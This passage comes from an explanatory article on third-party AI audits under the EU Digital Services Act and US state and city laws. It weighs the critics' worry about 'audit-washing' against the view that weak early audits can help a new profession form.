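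Virginia is at an earlier stage. A legislative commission will recommend how the state should license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### False legitimacy, or the start of a profession

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none, because a company can use it for the "audit-washing" that Meßmer and Degeling feared. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It also says New York City's law was probably too narrow to change what employers do.

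The first DSA reports partly support this criticism. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and found that all of them passed on rules about influencers' advertising, although their auditors interpreted the rules differently and tested compliance with varying rigour. But Compact notes that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, so the auditors weren't simply approving whatever their clients did. The false reassurance came more from positive conclusions with too little evidence than from invented passes.

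Defenders of early audits reply that people in a new profession have to learn by doing. Chapman expected auditors to vary in the first years of a new law, and sees this as a chance to find out what works. He suggests, for example, that other auditors copy the way YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a settings change.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the American laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen suffered because Enron went bankrupt and everyone could see that the accounts had been false. People harmed by a wrongly approved chatbot may never connect the harm to the audit, so the auditor has less to fear. Accountants also have detailed standards to apply, which AI auditors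 mostly lack.

Weak early audits are easier to defend under the DSA than in New York City. The Act makes platforms publish their reports, so outsiders could compare them and point out missing evidence, and later rounds fixed some of the faults. In New York, outsiders had 18 reports and no list of who owed one, so they could learn much less. A weak audit can help build a profession if critics can read it and a regulator can reject it. Illinois will publish its audits, but the engrossed bill lets companies redact the regulators' copies too, so only the company and its auditor may be able to tell whether an audit was any good.
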